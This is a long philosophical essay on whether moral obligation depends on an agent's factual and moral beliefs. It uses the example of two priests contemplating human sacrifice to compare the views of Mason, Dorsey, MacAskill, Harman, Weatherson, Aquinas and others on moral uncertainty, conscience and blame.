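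A priest could also ask that question, think about it as hard as anyone can, and conclude that gods deserve more than kings. He understands most of morality and has tried his best to do well by it, so Mason's account seems to imply that he does nothing subjectively wrong when he kills. If so, the objection applies to her account as well.

She might answer that there are limits to how badly someone can act and still count as trying to do well. Björnsson and Bykvist discuss her comparison with trying to be a good parent, which requires acting in a way that is not too far from how a good parent really acts. Killing an innocent man is presumably too far from doing well by morality. They object that she says too little about where these limits lie. If this priest's act goes beyond them, it is wrong because of what he does to the prisoner, not because he failed to make an effort.

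A person might also be inside the moral community in some respects and outside it in others. Flanders notes that Mason describes blame as "patchy", since we may blame someone in the ordinary way for some of her behaviour and in the detached way for the rest. If subjective obligations were patchy too, the priest could have them about lying and stealing but not about the rite. But the aunt could then say she has none about how she treats gay people, whereas Mason thinks people like her should know better.

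Mason instead treats membership as a threshold that a person passes by grasping enough of morality. Most people are above it, but JoJo is below it, and so is Bill, a character who grew up in a completely isolated community. Huck Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes it is wrong, is a borderline case. People and societies in transition from one morality to another may be borderline too, and Mason has no firm view about them. She thinks a theory need not give a neat answer about every complicated situation.

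That seems reasonable for blame, since we can be unsure how much of it a person deserves. It is less satisfying for obligation, because the priest must either kill or not kill. The threshold could also make moral education backfire. Suppose a priest understands so little about morality that he has no subjective obligations. A teacher shows him why he should be honest, fair and kind, but cannot change his mind about the god. Once he understands enough to pass the threshold, he can try to do well by morality. He may then acquire a duty to kill, unless Mason can specify a limit that rules it out.

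## Whether moral beliefs should count in the same way as factual beliefs

Facts-only subjectivism avoids the trouble with Mason's threshold because it ignores the agent's moral views, so a teacher can't give a priest a duty to kill by improving his other moral views. The view is a compromise between objectivism and full subjectivism, and its defenders have to explain why factual beliefs should matter if moral beliefs don't.

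### Credence and moral weight

Dorsey puts the compromise into a formula. He gives every moral reason a weight between −1, for the strongest possible reason against an act, and 1, for the strongest possible reason in favour of it. A person's credence in a claim is how strongly she believes it, from 0 to 1. In its simplest version, the formula multiplies the two:

weight of a subjective reason = credence in the fact × true moral weight of the fact

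A person subjectively ought to do whatever her subjective reasons favour most strongly. Suppose a driver who is late for a meeting comes to a blind crossing. Her credence that a pedestrian is coming is 0.3, and a pedestrian would be a reason of weight 0.8 to slow down. Her credence that nobody is coming is 0.7, but an empty crossing would be a reason of weight only 0.2 to keep up her speed, since being late just inconveniences people. The case for slowing down has a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the case for driving on 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so she ought to slow down, even though she believes the crossing is clear. If her credence that it is clear rose to 0.9, the weights would be 0.08 and 0.18, and she could drive on.

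The formula improves on the first of Ross's two accounts of subjective rightness, on which an act is subjectively right if it would be right in the situation the agent thinks she is in. The driver thinks nobody is coming, so on that account she should keep going, which is bad advice.

The formula uses the driver's own credences about the facts but not her opinion of how much an injured pedestrian matters. Dorsey defends this difference with the example of John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated Abraham Lincoln. Booth may have believed that he had an overwhelming moral reason to kill Lincoln because it would avenge the South. If his own estimate of that reason counted, he had an overwhelming subjective reason to commit murder, which Dorsey finds implausible. Dorsey compares him with a Booth who got only a fact wrong, thinking that killing Lincoln would prevent the Jim Crow segregation laws, and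 whom we would be less inclined to blame. Dorsey also doesn't think it would help to replace Booth's beliefs with his evidence, since Booth would probably have gone on valuing revenge whatever evidence he had.

Dorsey also argues from the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose a man falsely believes that he can save someone by leaping over a tall building. Dorsey says he has no reason to leap, because the fact that leaping would save her has no true weight for someone who cannot make the leap. If the man's own view of the weights counted, he would have a reason to do something impossible. This argument is weaker than the one about Booth. The man's mistake about his own powers is factual, so it is an odd case to use against counting moral beliefs. A full subjectivist can also avoid the result by adding, as Spelman does, that agents are obligated to do only what they can do.

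Dorsey offers his formula only as an account of subjective obligation. He keeps a separate, objective "ought" for judging whether someone did the right thing. But a facts-only subjectivist can borrow the formula and say that it describes the only kind of moral obligation there is.

### What the formula implies about the priests

Suppose that saving everyone from starvation is a reason of weight 1 to kill the prisoner, and that the prisoner's life is a reason of weight 0.6 to spare him. The first priest is 90 percent sure that the sun will fail without a death, and certain that his knife will kill. His reason to kill the prisoner has weight 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and his reason to spare him has weight 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so he ought to kill him. This would still be true if he were only 61 percent sure about the sun.

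The second priest is certain that killing the prisoner will give the god the blood it wants. He thinks this is a very weighty reason, but its true weight is 0, so it adds 1 × 0 = 0 to the case for killing. The prisoner's life still has a weight of 0.6, so the priest ought to spare him. Dorsey thinks any version of the formula should give results like this, because a fact with no moral weight does not become a reason just because someone believes it is one.

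So the compromise removes only half of the human sacrifice objection. It still gives the first priest a duty to kill, even if he has ignored ten years in which the sun rose without a sacrifice. That duty is easier to accept, because he weighs lives by the true moral standard and is wrong only about astronomy. But someone who thinks the prisoner has a right not to be killed because of another man's mistake will also object to facts-only subjectivism.

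### Why moral risk might matter too

The compromise also looks arbitrary. We expect people to take account of the chance that a bottle contains poison, so perhaps they should also take account of the chance that an act is wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that they should. They first argue that people have good reason to be unsure about many moral questions, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people tend to be overconfident. In psychological studies of other topics, people who said they were 98 percent certain were wrong about 30 percent of the time.

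In one of their examples, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but finds it plausible that it does. The risotto is permissible either way, while the foie gras is wrong if animal welfare has moral value. It seems inappropriate for Jane to order the foie gras, even if animal welfare turns out to have no moral value.

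Another example adapts Jackson's drug case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of medicine and two patients who will die without it, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne but leave her disabled, with a welfare of 50, or cure Charlotte completely, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the vial, both will live with a welfare of 49. Susan is certain that she should maximise total welfare, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

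| Susan's choice | Value if only Anne's welfare counts | Value if both count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Anne the whole vial | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Give Charlotte the whole vial | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, just as Jill's safe drug was certain not to be the best one. Yet it seems reckless for Susan to do anything else. If chimpanzees do in fact count equally, facts-only subjectivism implies that Susan ought to give Charlotte the whole vial and let Anne die, even though she thinks this view of chimpanzees is as likely to be false as true. Objectivism implies the same, because Susan knows all the relevant facts. Anyone who rejected objectivism because it implies that Jill ought to give a drug that might kill her patient should find this uncomfortable.

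MacAskill and his co-authors strengthen the case by supposing that Susan could pay five dollars for a letter from her future self, explaining what she will conclude about chimpanzees after long reflection. It seems obvious that she ought to buy it. But whichever moral view is true, buying the letter and then doing the right thing is slightly worse than just doing the right thing, so a theory that ignores her moral uncertainty cannot explain why she should pay.

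### Hedging about the rite

In cases like Susan's, where the moral views share a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues think a person should maximise expected choiceworthiness. To do this, she multiplies how good an act would be according to each moral view by how likely she thinks that view is to be true, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* defends this rule against rivals such as "My Favorite Theory", on which a person follows the view she finds most likely. Hedden opposes moral hedging but points out that My Favorite Theory ignores the views she finds less likely. Someone might be 51 percent confident that having an abortion is slightly better than not having one, and 49 percent confident that it is monstrous. On My Favorite Theory, she should have the abortion.

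Now suppose the second priest has doubts. He knows what the killing will do, and he is 80 percent confident that the rite is a good deed worth 10. But he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is simply murder, worth −100. The expected value of killing the prisoner is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = 8 − 20 = −12

Sparing the prisoner has a value of 0, so the priest ought to spare him, even though he thinks the rite is probably his duty. Counting the priest's moral beliefs protects the prisoner here, because his doubts count as well as his convictions. This is the kind of hedging Spelman had in mind when he suggested that even a careful Hitler would probably have acted wrongly by his own standards.

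But the protection depends on how much the priest thinks is at stake for the god. If the rite would be worth 10,000 instead of 10, the sum is 8,000 − 20 = 7,980, and he ought to kill. The answer changes once the rite is worth more than 25. As with Zimmerman's expectable value, a moral view that the priest hardly believes can determine what he ought to do, just because the stakes are so high if it is true. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss this problem under the name "fanaticism" and think their account can solve it. The problem also arises with factual uncertainty, since a small chance that the sun will fail can have the same effect on what the first priest ought to do.

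Hedging also does not help in the original case, because the priest has no doubts to weigh against the value he places on the rite.

### Comparing one morality with another

It matters a great deal, then, whether the priest's religion values the rite at 10 or at 10,000. Hedden argues that there is usually no fact about this. He writes the rule that MacAskill and others favour as follows:

IE(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) · EMVᵢ(A)

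P(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in moral theory Tᵢ, EMVᵢ(A) is the expected moral value of act A according to that theory, and IE(A) is the act's total across all the theories. The total makes sense only if every theory measures value in the same units.

A moral theory may rank acts and specify how the gaps between them compare. The priest's religion might teach that a human sacrifice is better than incense, that incense is better than nothing, and that the first gap is nine times as large as the second. But we could multiply all the religion's values by a thousand without changing these teachings. So the teachings do not determine how the worth of a sacrifice compares with the evil of murder according to a morality that gives the god no weight.

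Hedden shows that an arbitrary way of comparing value across moral theories can have extreme results. Suppose someone is unsure whether to rank worlds by total happiness or by average happiness. She can raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but this would halve average happiness. If she uses the total as the value for one theory and the average for the other, she should go ahead unless she is more than 99.99999999 percent confident that average happiness is what matters. She could multiply the averages by some large number, but any number she picked would be just as arbitrary.

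Andrew Sepielli once proposed setting the scale by finding a case where the theories agree. These theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, whose happiness is 10, 4 or 2, so we could give those worlds the same values on both. But they also agree about the relative gaps between worlds with two inhabitants at those levels. If we match the theories on the one-person worlds, the two-person worlds get values of 20, 8 and 4 on the first theory and 10, 4 and 2 on the second. If we match them on the two-person worlds instead, they no longer match on the one-person worlds. Sepielli has since given up the proposal.

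Some theories don't fit the formula. If a theory forbids any risk of murder, however small the risk and however many people one might rescue, then no finite number can represent how bad murder is. If we call it infinitely bad, the slightest credence in the ban outweighs everything else. The prisoner would then be spared, unless the priest's religion made the god's claim infinite too. Theories that allow people to do less than the best are also hard to fit. Suppose someone is almost certain that giving to charity is admirable but optional, and has a faint suspicion that she ought to save the money. If the first view scores the two options equally, her faint suspicion is enough to make saving the money what she ought to do. Jane's choice between foie gras and risotto has the same structure, though the advice seems much better in her case.

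These difficulties rule out a general formula more clearly than they rule out hedging. Hedden admits that there could be facts about what morally uncertain people ought to do that no formula captures, and that he has no compelling argument against this. Both views Susan is considering count Anne's welfare in the same way, so she can compare them without inventing a scale. The priest is in a worse position because his two moralities have little in common on which to base a comparison.

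### Harman's argument from blame

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that the whole project rests on a mistake. She uses the name "Uncertaintism" for the view that a person's moral uncertainty helps determine what she subjectively ought to do. Her argument runs as follows:

1. If Uncertaintism is true, someone who is certain of a false moral view subjectively ought to do what that view requires.
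2. A person is to blame for an act only if she subjectively ought not to have done it.
3. So if Uncertaintism is true, nobody is to blame for acting on a false moral view of which she is certain.
4. Some people are to blame for acting on such views.
5. Therefore, Uncertaintism is false.

Harman supports the fourth line with the example of Max, who works for a Mafia family. Max is convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests are at stake, and he would be ashamed to refuse. He knows that he is killing innocent people, which Harman thinks is enough to make him blameworthy. On this view, Max can be blameworthy even if he formed his beliefs responsibly. He may have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the objections, and concluded that other people had fallen for a "wimpy" morality. Harman says that ethics is hard and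 that people who reason about it responsibly still make terrible mistakes.

Harman's own view, which she calls Actualism, is that a person's moral beliefs are usually irrelevant to what that person subjectively ought to do. Like Dorsey, Harman applies the true morality to the agent's factual beliefs. She tests the view on Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob is 90 percent sure that he ought to keep the promise. But he has been listening to a speaker who holds that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the speaker is right. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, hedging requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach Sue to drive, and that Sue could reasonably resent him for refusing, even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

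Bernard, a slaveholder in the early nineteenth century, is 90 percent sure that he has a duty to beat slaves who disobey and 10 percent persuaded by the abolitionists. Hedging and Actualism both imply that he should not beat anyone. On Harman's view, though, the reason is that he knows he would be beating people whom he holds captive, and his doubts are irrelevant. This seems right, because if his doubts were the reason, Bernard could get rid of his duty not to beat anyone by getting rid of his doubts.

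Bob and Susan are in similar positions, since each must decide whether to guard against a moral view that may be false. Yet hedging seems sensible for Susan and wrong for Bob. This is probably because we think chimpanzees might matter as much as people, but do not think women might have a duty not to drive. If so, our sympathy with Susan reflects our own uncertainty as well as hers, and it gives less support to a general rule about following one's moral credences. MacAskill and colleagues note that one could restrict hedging to reasonable moral views, excluding those of Nazis, for example. That would resolve Bob's case, and presumably the second priest's. But the agent's own beliefs cannot determine which views are reasonable, so this restriction gives up much of what full subjectivists wanted.

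The second line of Harman's argument is open to question. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest that the "ought" of moral uncertainty may be one of rationality, which concerns how well a person's choices fit her beliefs and preferences. They also mention Christian Tarsney's more radical approach, on which only the fit between a person's intentions and her beliefs matters. A murderer can be perfectly rational in this sense and still be to blame. Harman accepts that we can ask what Bob should do *if* he is guided by his moral credences, but she thinks the answer is of no interest, because he should not be guided by them. She compares it to asking how old someone should believe the earth is if she ignores the scientists and listens only to a friend who thinks it is 6,000 years old. Sepielli disputes this in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, arguing that uncertaintism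 can avoid the conclusions Harman objects to without becoming trivial.

Even if Sepielli is right, full subjectivists gain little from an "ought" of rationality. They hold that the second priest has a *moral obligation* to kill, but the fact that killing fits his beliefs does not show that he has one. A full subjectivist like Spelman has to reject Harman's fourth line instead and deny that a sufficiently careful Max is to blame for his killings. Harman admits that the line is controversial and does not claim to prove it.

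Harman supports her position by comparing action with belief. Mary is convinced that a bad way of reasoning is good. When it leads her to a conclusion that her evidence does not support, she should not accept that conclusion, even though her own standards tell her to. Harman argues that, likewise, a person's moral standards do not determine how she should act. The comparison has limits, however. George reasons well, but someone he respects has told him that his way of reasoning is bad, and he has a 10 percent credence that this is true. Plausibly, he should be a little less confident in his conclusion. If so, what we think about our own standards sometimes matters, though it does not settle everything. Harman does not deny this about George, but she replies that morality may work differently from belief.

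Harman's argument also applies to full-blown prospectivism. If Max's family and teachers all told him the same thing, he might even be justified in his moral views, assuming other people's word can justify such views at all. She thinks he would still be to blame.

Harman acknowledges that actualism also has an awkward result. A perfectly reliable oracle tells Arthur that pressing a green button is morally required. Arthur has terrible moral views, so he concludes that the button must do one of the terrible things he considers duties. Actualism applies the true morality to this factual belief and implies that he should not press the button, even though pressing it would do good and the oracle has told him that he should. Similarly, a priest convinced that a god who demands blood must be perfectly just might conclude that the god would never demand it unless the sun were really in danger. His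 moral error would have produced a factual one, and facts-only subjectivism would then give him a duty to kill.

### Weatherson's externalism

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral recklessness is wrong. He compares two cases. In the first, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and finds an unmarked bottle, which she is fairly sure contains syrup but which might contain arsenic. In the second, Martha is deciding whether to eat steak. She has studied the arguments and concluded, correctly in this example, that eating meat is permissible, though she isn't certain. It would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but Weatherson thinks Martha may eat the steak.

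Weatherson first criticises the simplest principle on which Martha would be wrong to eat steak, namely that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha accepts this principle, thinks that eating steak is almost certainly permissible, and knows that eating vegetables is. The principle then implies that eating steak is definitely wrong, so she cannot coherently remain unsure about meat. This is absurd, since the question is hard. MacAskill and his co-authors avoid the contradiction by distinguishing two levels of "ought". Martha can be unsure whether eating meat is wrong at the first level and sure that, given her doubts, she ought at the second level to avoid it. Weatherson doubts that moves of this kind help. He suspects that the more complicated principles get their appeal from the simple one he has rejected.

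Hedden's main objection concerns motives. Carla is worried about poisoning people, but Martha knows what happens to the cow, so if she orders tofu to play safe, she can only be worried about doing wrong, whatever wrongness consists in. The philosopher Michael Smith calls this concern a fetish, because good people care about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends, not just about doing whatever is right. Hedden agrees with a limited version of the point. He thinks it is fetishistic to want to hedge against being wrong, but not to think harder about a moral question.

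The objection seems overstated. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can care both about others and about whether she is treating them rightly. Someone who did not care at all about treating others rightly would have no reason to change when she discovered that she had been acting badly. They also describe an agent who is unsure whether macho toughness is a virtue or a vice, and who can choose between an act that shows it and one that shows compassion. If she prefers the compassionate act, she is worried about displaying a particular vice, not about wrongness in the abstract. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, adds that the quality of a person's motives does not bear on whether the norm she follows is true, at least not in the way that Weatherson needs. Even if a doctor split the vial only because she feared doing wrong, splitting it could still be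 what she ought to do.

In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson (2019) defends the more general position that what matters is living up to the correct principles, whatever one's own are. He grants that people should conform to their own principles if these are good, but "that's because they are good, not because they are one's own" (quoted in Field's 2020 review of the book). One of his main examples is Robespierre, who sent people to the guillotine during the French Revolution in accordance with principles he sincerely held.

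Weatherson also gives a case that tests the comparison between factual and moral risk. As Russell (2020) describes it in another review of *Normative Externalism*, a woman's friend wants a mid- to late-term abortion, and the woman is unsure whether this is as bad as killing a young child. She could help, which might make her an accomplice to murder. She could report her friend to the authorities, which might be a gross betrayal. Or she could do nothing, which would avoid both disasters. If her uncertainty were about the facts, as Jill's is, she should take this safe course. But Weatherson thinks that in the moral case she should either help or report her friend, depending on which is really right.

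This verdict is hard to accept from anyone who is unsure about abortion. But Susan's case supports hedging more clearly, because her safe option does good on both views, while in the abortion case the woman who does nothing only avoids doing wrong.

Weatherson poses a dilemma for anyone who would replace a person's moral beliefs with the principles it is rational for him to accept. If "rational" means that the principles fit with everything else he believes, a consistent fanatic can satisfy the requirement. If it means that the evidence supports them, the standard is external to him after all, since he may be unable to see what his evidence supports. Russell thinks there is an intermediate standard, which is doing the best one can with the evidence one has and should have. He thinks Robespierre fails this test because Robespierre ignored what was obvious. But Russell offers the test as a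 condition for being blameless, not for acting rightly. In his view, if Huck Finn had done his best to weigh the question and then handed Jim over to the slave catchers, Huck would have been blameless but would still have done wrong.

### What could justify the difference

Hedden asks whether the main reasons for having a subjective "ought" extend to moral beliefs. One reason is that we often can't know the facts. You can't work out just by thinking whether the pills in your hand are painkillers or rat poison. But if basic moral truths can be known by reflection alone, as many philosophers think, then nobody is cut off from them in the same way. This is a real difference, though a priest might reflect for years and still reach the wrong answer.

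A second reason is that people need guidance. Hedden replies that someone who is unsure about morality already has good reasons to keep thinking about it, and doesn't need a special "ought" for that. But Susan has to act before she can think any further, so this reply gives her no guidance.

The third reason is that ignorance of the facts excuses people from blame. Hedden is not convinced that ignorance of morality does the same, but he argues that even if it did, nothing would follow about what people ought to do. A brutal childhood may partly excuse a violent man, yet there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent. This is a good point, but it threatens facts-only subjectivism too. If someone can be excused for an act without it being true that they ought to have done it, then objectivists can say, as they always have, that Chen's ignorance of the facts excuses her for setting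 off the bomb without making it true that she ought to have flipped the switch.

Harman's account of blame suggests a better explanation of how the two kinds of belief differ. She holds that people are to blame for wrongdoing when they do it because they care too little about what in fact matters morally, such as other people's lives. A factual mistake can lead someone who cares about all the right things to do harm, as it does the first priest. The second priest's moral error consists partly in not caring enough that he is killing an innocent man. Harman therefore thinks that people like him are blameworthy for their moral beliefs as well as their acts. This gives us a reason to blame the two priests differently that does not depend on how sincere or careful either was. But because the reason concerns blame, an objectivist can accept all of this and still maintain that neither priest ought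 to kill.

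## The objectivist answer about conscience and blame

Objectivists hold that both priests do wrong, whatever they believe. Blame is a separate question, so an objectivist can hold that one priest deserves it and the other does not.

But if the second priest ought not to kill the prisoner, he ought to spare him, which he is convinced would be a grave wrong. Objectivism therefore seems to require a sincere person to act against his conscience. Most people admire those who refuse to do that. Coady (2023), in *The Significance and Complexity of Conscience*, points out that such people often say not only that the act would be wrong, but also that they couldn't live with themselves if they did it. A person who regularly overrode convictions of this kind would lose something valuable, even if some of them were false.

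Medieval Christians had a special reason to think about this problem, because the New Testament describes people who believed they were serving God when they killed Christ's followers.

### Acting against a mistaken conscience

In *On Sin*, an extract from his *Ethics*, the twelfth-century philosopher Abelard discusses those who persecuted Christ and the martyrs because they thought it would please God. He defines sin as contempt for God, or as consenting to something that one believes one should not consent to, and concludes that the persecutors did not sin by this definition. He also doesn't count ignorance or even lack of faith as a sin, though he thinks nobody can be saved without faith.

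He then raises an objection. Christ asked God to forgive the people who were crucifying him, and Stephen, the first Christian martyr, prayed that God would not hold "this sin" against the men who were stoning him. Forgiving someone normally means sparing him a punishment that his fault deserved, so it seems that these people must have been at fault. In an introduction to the extract in *On Sin*, Constant Mews observes that the discussion is as much a reading of the Gospel as a reflection on ethics.

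Abelard can reply with a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard (1079—1142)* explains. A person sins in act if he breaks the natural law, and he sins in fault only if he does so intentionally. Those who crucified Christ sinned in act but not in fault, because they believed that God required the execution. Judas helped to bring about the same event and differed from them only in his intention. He sinned in fault because he betrayed a man he took to be the messiah.

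Sinning in act but not in fault closely resembles blameless wrongdoing. Abelard also denies that sincerity is enough to make a person good, since a good person must have correct beliefs about what shows love of God and neighbour. But he adds that the people who crucified Christ would have sinned if they had done otherwise, and that it is worse to sin in fault than in act. If so, the second priest would do worse by sparing the prisoner than by killing him. This may be right about how guilty each choice would make him. But we can infer from this which choice he ought to make only if his guilt matters more than the prisoner's life, which an objectivist will deny.

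A century later, Thomas Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6*, asked whether a mistaken conscience binds, meaning that acting against it is bad, and whether it excuses, meaning that acting on it is not bad. He answered that it always binds but only sometimes excuses.

Aquinas rejects the view of some earlier theologians that a mistaken conscience binds only in matters that are otherwise indifferent. On that view, a man sins by picking up a leaf if his conscience forbids it, but he may ignore his conscience if it commands something evil. The second priest could then disregard his conscience without doing anything bad. Aquinas disagrees because people choose things as they judge them to be. If a man mistakenly judges that it is bad to abstain from fornication and abstains anyway, he chooses what he takes to be bad, and this makes his choice bad although abstaining is good.

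An objector cites Augustine, who said that a proconsul's order does not bind anyone if it conflicts with the emperor's. Aquinas agrees, as long as people know about the conflict. But he argues that a man who mistakes the proconsul's order for the emperor's and ignores it shows contempt for the emperor. In the same way, someone who mistakes his own judgement for God's command and ignores it shows contempt for God.

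Whether a mistaken conscience excuses someone depends on how he came to be mistaken. Ignorance is no excuse if he wanted to be ignorant, or if he negligently failed to learn what he was obligated to know. A man who sleeps with a woman he honestly believes is his wife has an excuse, as Abelard had also concluded, because he is ignorant of a circumstance. But a man who believes he has a duty to sleep with someone else's wife has no excuse, because he is ignorant of God's law, which he is obligated to know.

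The two husbands differ in much the same way as the two priests. The first priest has an excuse if he was not careless about the sun and if it would be permissible to kill one person to save everyone. The second has no excuse, so his choice is bad whether he kills the prisoner or spares him. Aquinas's explanation is that a choice is good only if the act is good and the person judges it to be good, and is bad otherwise. A mistaken conscience can therefore make the choice of a good act bad, but it cannot make the choice of a bad act good.

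Such a person sins whatever he does, which may seem unfair. But he can escape by correcting his mistaken conscience, because his ignorance is voluntary. Aquinas compares him to a man who seeks empty glory, who sins if he does his duty for the sake of glory and also if he neglects it, but who can escape by giving up his bad motive.

This is a good answer for a priest who has refused to think, but it is less convincing for the careful priest, who spent years questioning his belief. He did not choose his ignorance or fall into it through negligence, so by Aquinas's own principle he seems to have an excuse. To condemn him, one has to assume that nobody can be ignorant of so basic a part of God's law without negligence, and it is hard to say what this priest neglected. He also cannot correct his mistake at will. If he postpones the killing to think further, he does so while believing that the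 god deserves blood today, so even the delay may go against his conscience.

### Whether conscience can be mistaken

The problem would disappear if nobody's conscience could be mistaken. Immanuel Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that "an erring conscience is an absurdity", and that someone who has followed his conscience has done all that can be required of him. Although these remarks seem to either acquit the second priest or imply that nobody like him could exist, Kant admits in the same passage that a person can be mistaken about whether something is a duty. Kahn argues in *Kant's Theory of Conscience* that the remark about absurdity is a very specific claim with no bearing on the problem of moral knowledge.

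Commentators disagree about what the claim is. *Kant's Conception of Conscience* reports that some understand Kant's notion of conscience as a special kind of moral judgement and others as a kind of feeling. It finds neither reading helpful. *An erring conscience is an absurdity* (2019) argues that Kant changed his mind around 1790 and came to regard conscience as purely "second-order". On this reading, a person uses his conscience to assess his own moral judging, not the act itself.

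If that is right, the priest can be wrong about what the god deserves even if his conscience is infallible. His conscience judges whether he examined the matter honestly, and a person can know that better than what gods deserve. Still, people deceive themselves about how carefully they have thought. And if the priest has examined his belief honestly, his conscience will acquit him and he will kill the prisoner.

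Kant's other claim, that nothing more can be required of such a person, is about guilt and innocence. An objectivist can accept it as such and say that the careful priest has done everything he needed to do to escape blame, but has not done what he ought to do. Kant's view therefore lets her acquit the priest, but it doesn't settle whether he has any duty to follow his conscience.

### A duty to follow one's conscience

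An objectivist could say that people have an objective obligation to follow their conscience. In the blog post *Between subjective and objective obligation*, Pruss (2019) imagines Helmut, a German soldier in 1944 who knows that his country's war is unjust but believes that as a soldier he has a duty to kill enemy combatants. Pruss says that Helmut has an objective obligation not to shoot them and a subjective obligation to kill them.

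In a comment on the post, Heath White suggests replacing subjective obligations with the single principle that if someone thinks he is objectively obligated to do something, he is. Helmut then has two conflicting objective duties and "no way to go right". White accepts this, and asks how someone so mistaken is supposed to go right.

Likewise, the second priest will violate a duty whether he kills or spares the prisoner. This result is easier to accept than it may seem. Someone who promises the same spare room to two friends will wrong one of them whatever he does, and a false moral belief could put a person in a similar position, even if he is not at fault for holding it. Violating a duty is also not the same as deserving blame, so a priest who cannot act rightly may still be able to avoid blame.

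The conflict would be intolerable if it left no answer about what the priest ought to do overall. But the duty not to kill is surely weightier than the duty to follow conscience, so he ought overall to spare the prisoner. It is regrettable that he must act against his own conviction to do so, but he can still do what he ought. If the duty to follow conscience were weightier, he ought to kill, and objectivism would have the same implication as full subjectivism.

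A less tolerable consequence of White's principle is that the priest has an objective duty to kill, though an outweighed one, just because he thinks he has it. Pruss makes a similar complaint about the case of Helmut. We want to say that Helmut is mistaken in thinking he has an objective duty to kill the enemy, but White's principle implies that he is right about having the duty and wrong only about why he has it and whether killing is permissible.

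Another commenter, Helen Watt, prefers a negative duty not to act in bad conscience. She compares acting in bad conscience to making a reasonable choice out of spite, since in both cases the person's state of mind makes the choice wrong. Under her version, the priest has no duty to kill.

| What the second priest does | Duty not to kill | Duty not to act in bad conscience |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the prisoner, believing he should | Violated | Fulfilled |
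| Spares him, believing he should not | Fulfilled | Violated |
| Changes his mind and spares him | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

The priest can fulfil both duties by changing his mind and then sparing the prisoner. Watt admits that this may be practically impossible at a given moment, for example when someone has a split second to make a very complicated decision. In that case, she says, a wrong choice made in good conscience is still wrong but may not be culpable. Her view resembles Aquinas's in that conscience can rule acts out but cannot make an act right. Coady quotes a similar remark by Socrates, who said that his inner voice forbade him to do things but never commanded him to do anything.

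Pruss also objects that White's principle doesn't help people who can see that their duties conflict. Suppose Dave and his young daughter are on a desert island for three months, and the only sources of protein are chicken and a food to which she is moderately allergic. Dave is 99.9 percent confident that chickens do not have the same rights as humans, which is enough for him to believe that he ought to feed her chicken. But that would mean killing a thousand chickens, and he also believes that he ought not to take even a 0.1 percent risk of killing a thousand beings with human rights just to prevent an allergic reaction. Helmut at least has a clear course of action because he is aware of only one of his duties, whereas Dave is aware of both and can't use White's principle to decide which to follow.

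There is a similar problem for Watt's version in the case of Jill, who knows that drug A, the only safe drug, is not her best option. If she is an objectivist, a duty never to do what one thinks is objectively wrong would forbid her to give drug A.

An objectivist can avoid this by saying that a person's conscience is her final judgement about what to do given the risks, not her judgement about which act is objectively right. Jill can then give drug A in good conscience. But many philosophers would call this final judgement a judgement about what she *subjectively* ought to do, and White's principle was supposed to make the subjective "ought" unnecessary.

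### Whether moral ignorance excuses

Even if the second priest ought to spare the prisoner, he may not deserve blame for killing him. Philosophers mostly agree that an honest mistake of fact can excuse someone from blame. In *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, Harman (2019) gives the example of Anne, who poisons her sick husband with something she has every reason to believe is the cure. Anne is not to blame if she handled her beliefs responsibly.

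Gideon Rosen and Zimmerman think that moral ignorance excuses in the same way. According to Harman's summary of Rosen's 2004 article "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility", Rosen holds that a person who doesn't know she is acting wrongly is to blame only if her act results from her having knowingly neglected a duty to think about a moral question or consider an objection. A priest who knew that he ought to examine the rite, and chose not to, could be to blame for the killing. The careful priest could not be, and neither could a priest who was careless without realising it. Few wrongdoers can be shown to meet this condition.

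Harman argues that Anne's case gives this view no support. Anne might be blameless because she didn't know she was poisoning her husband, or because she didn't know she was doing something wrong. The first explanation is sufficient, because it isn't wrong to give someone what you believe is a cure, and Anne did not believe she was doing anything worse. It also allows us to blame a woman who spoons something into a man's coffee when she thinks it equally likely to be sugar or poison. She doesn't know that she is poisoning him, but she knows she is taking an even chance of doing so, and taking that chance is wrong.

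Harman's ancient slaveholder does not share Anne's excuse. He has never thought that slavery might be wrong, but he has no false beliefs about the facts. He knows that being a slave is horrible, and he thinks that if someone had captured him, it would have been permissible to keep him as a slave. Because he knows what he is doing to people, his ignorance is only moral. The second priest is in the same position, since he knows he is killing a man who has done nothing to deserve it.

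This shows that one can consistently excuse Anne and blame the slaveholder, but it doesn't show that the slaveholder is to blame. Rosen's supporters might also argue that people are to blame only for acts that are subjectively wrong or for mismanaging their beliefs. They might add that it is never subjectively wrong to do what one believes is permissible, and conclude that moral ignorance is an excuse. Harman accepts the principle about blame but says that the claim about subjective wrongness assumes what the two sides dispute. But if she assumes that only factual beliefs determine what is subjectively wrong, she has likewise assumed her answer about the slaveholder.

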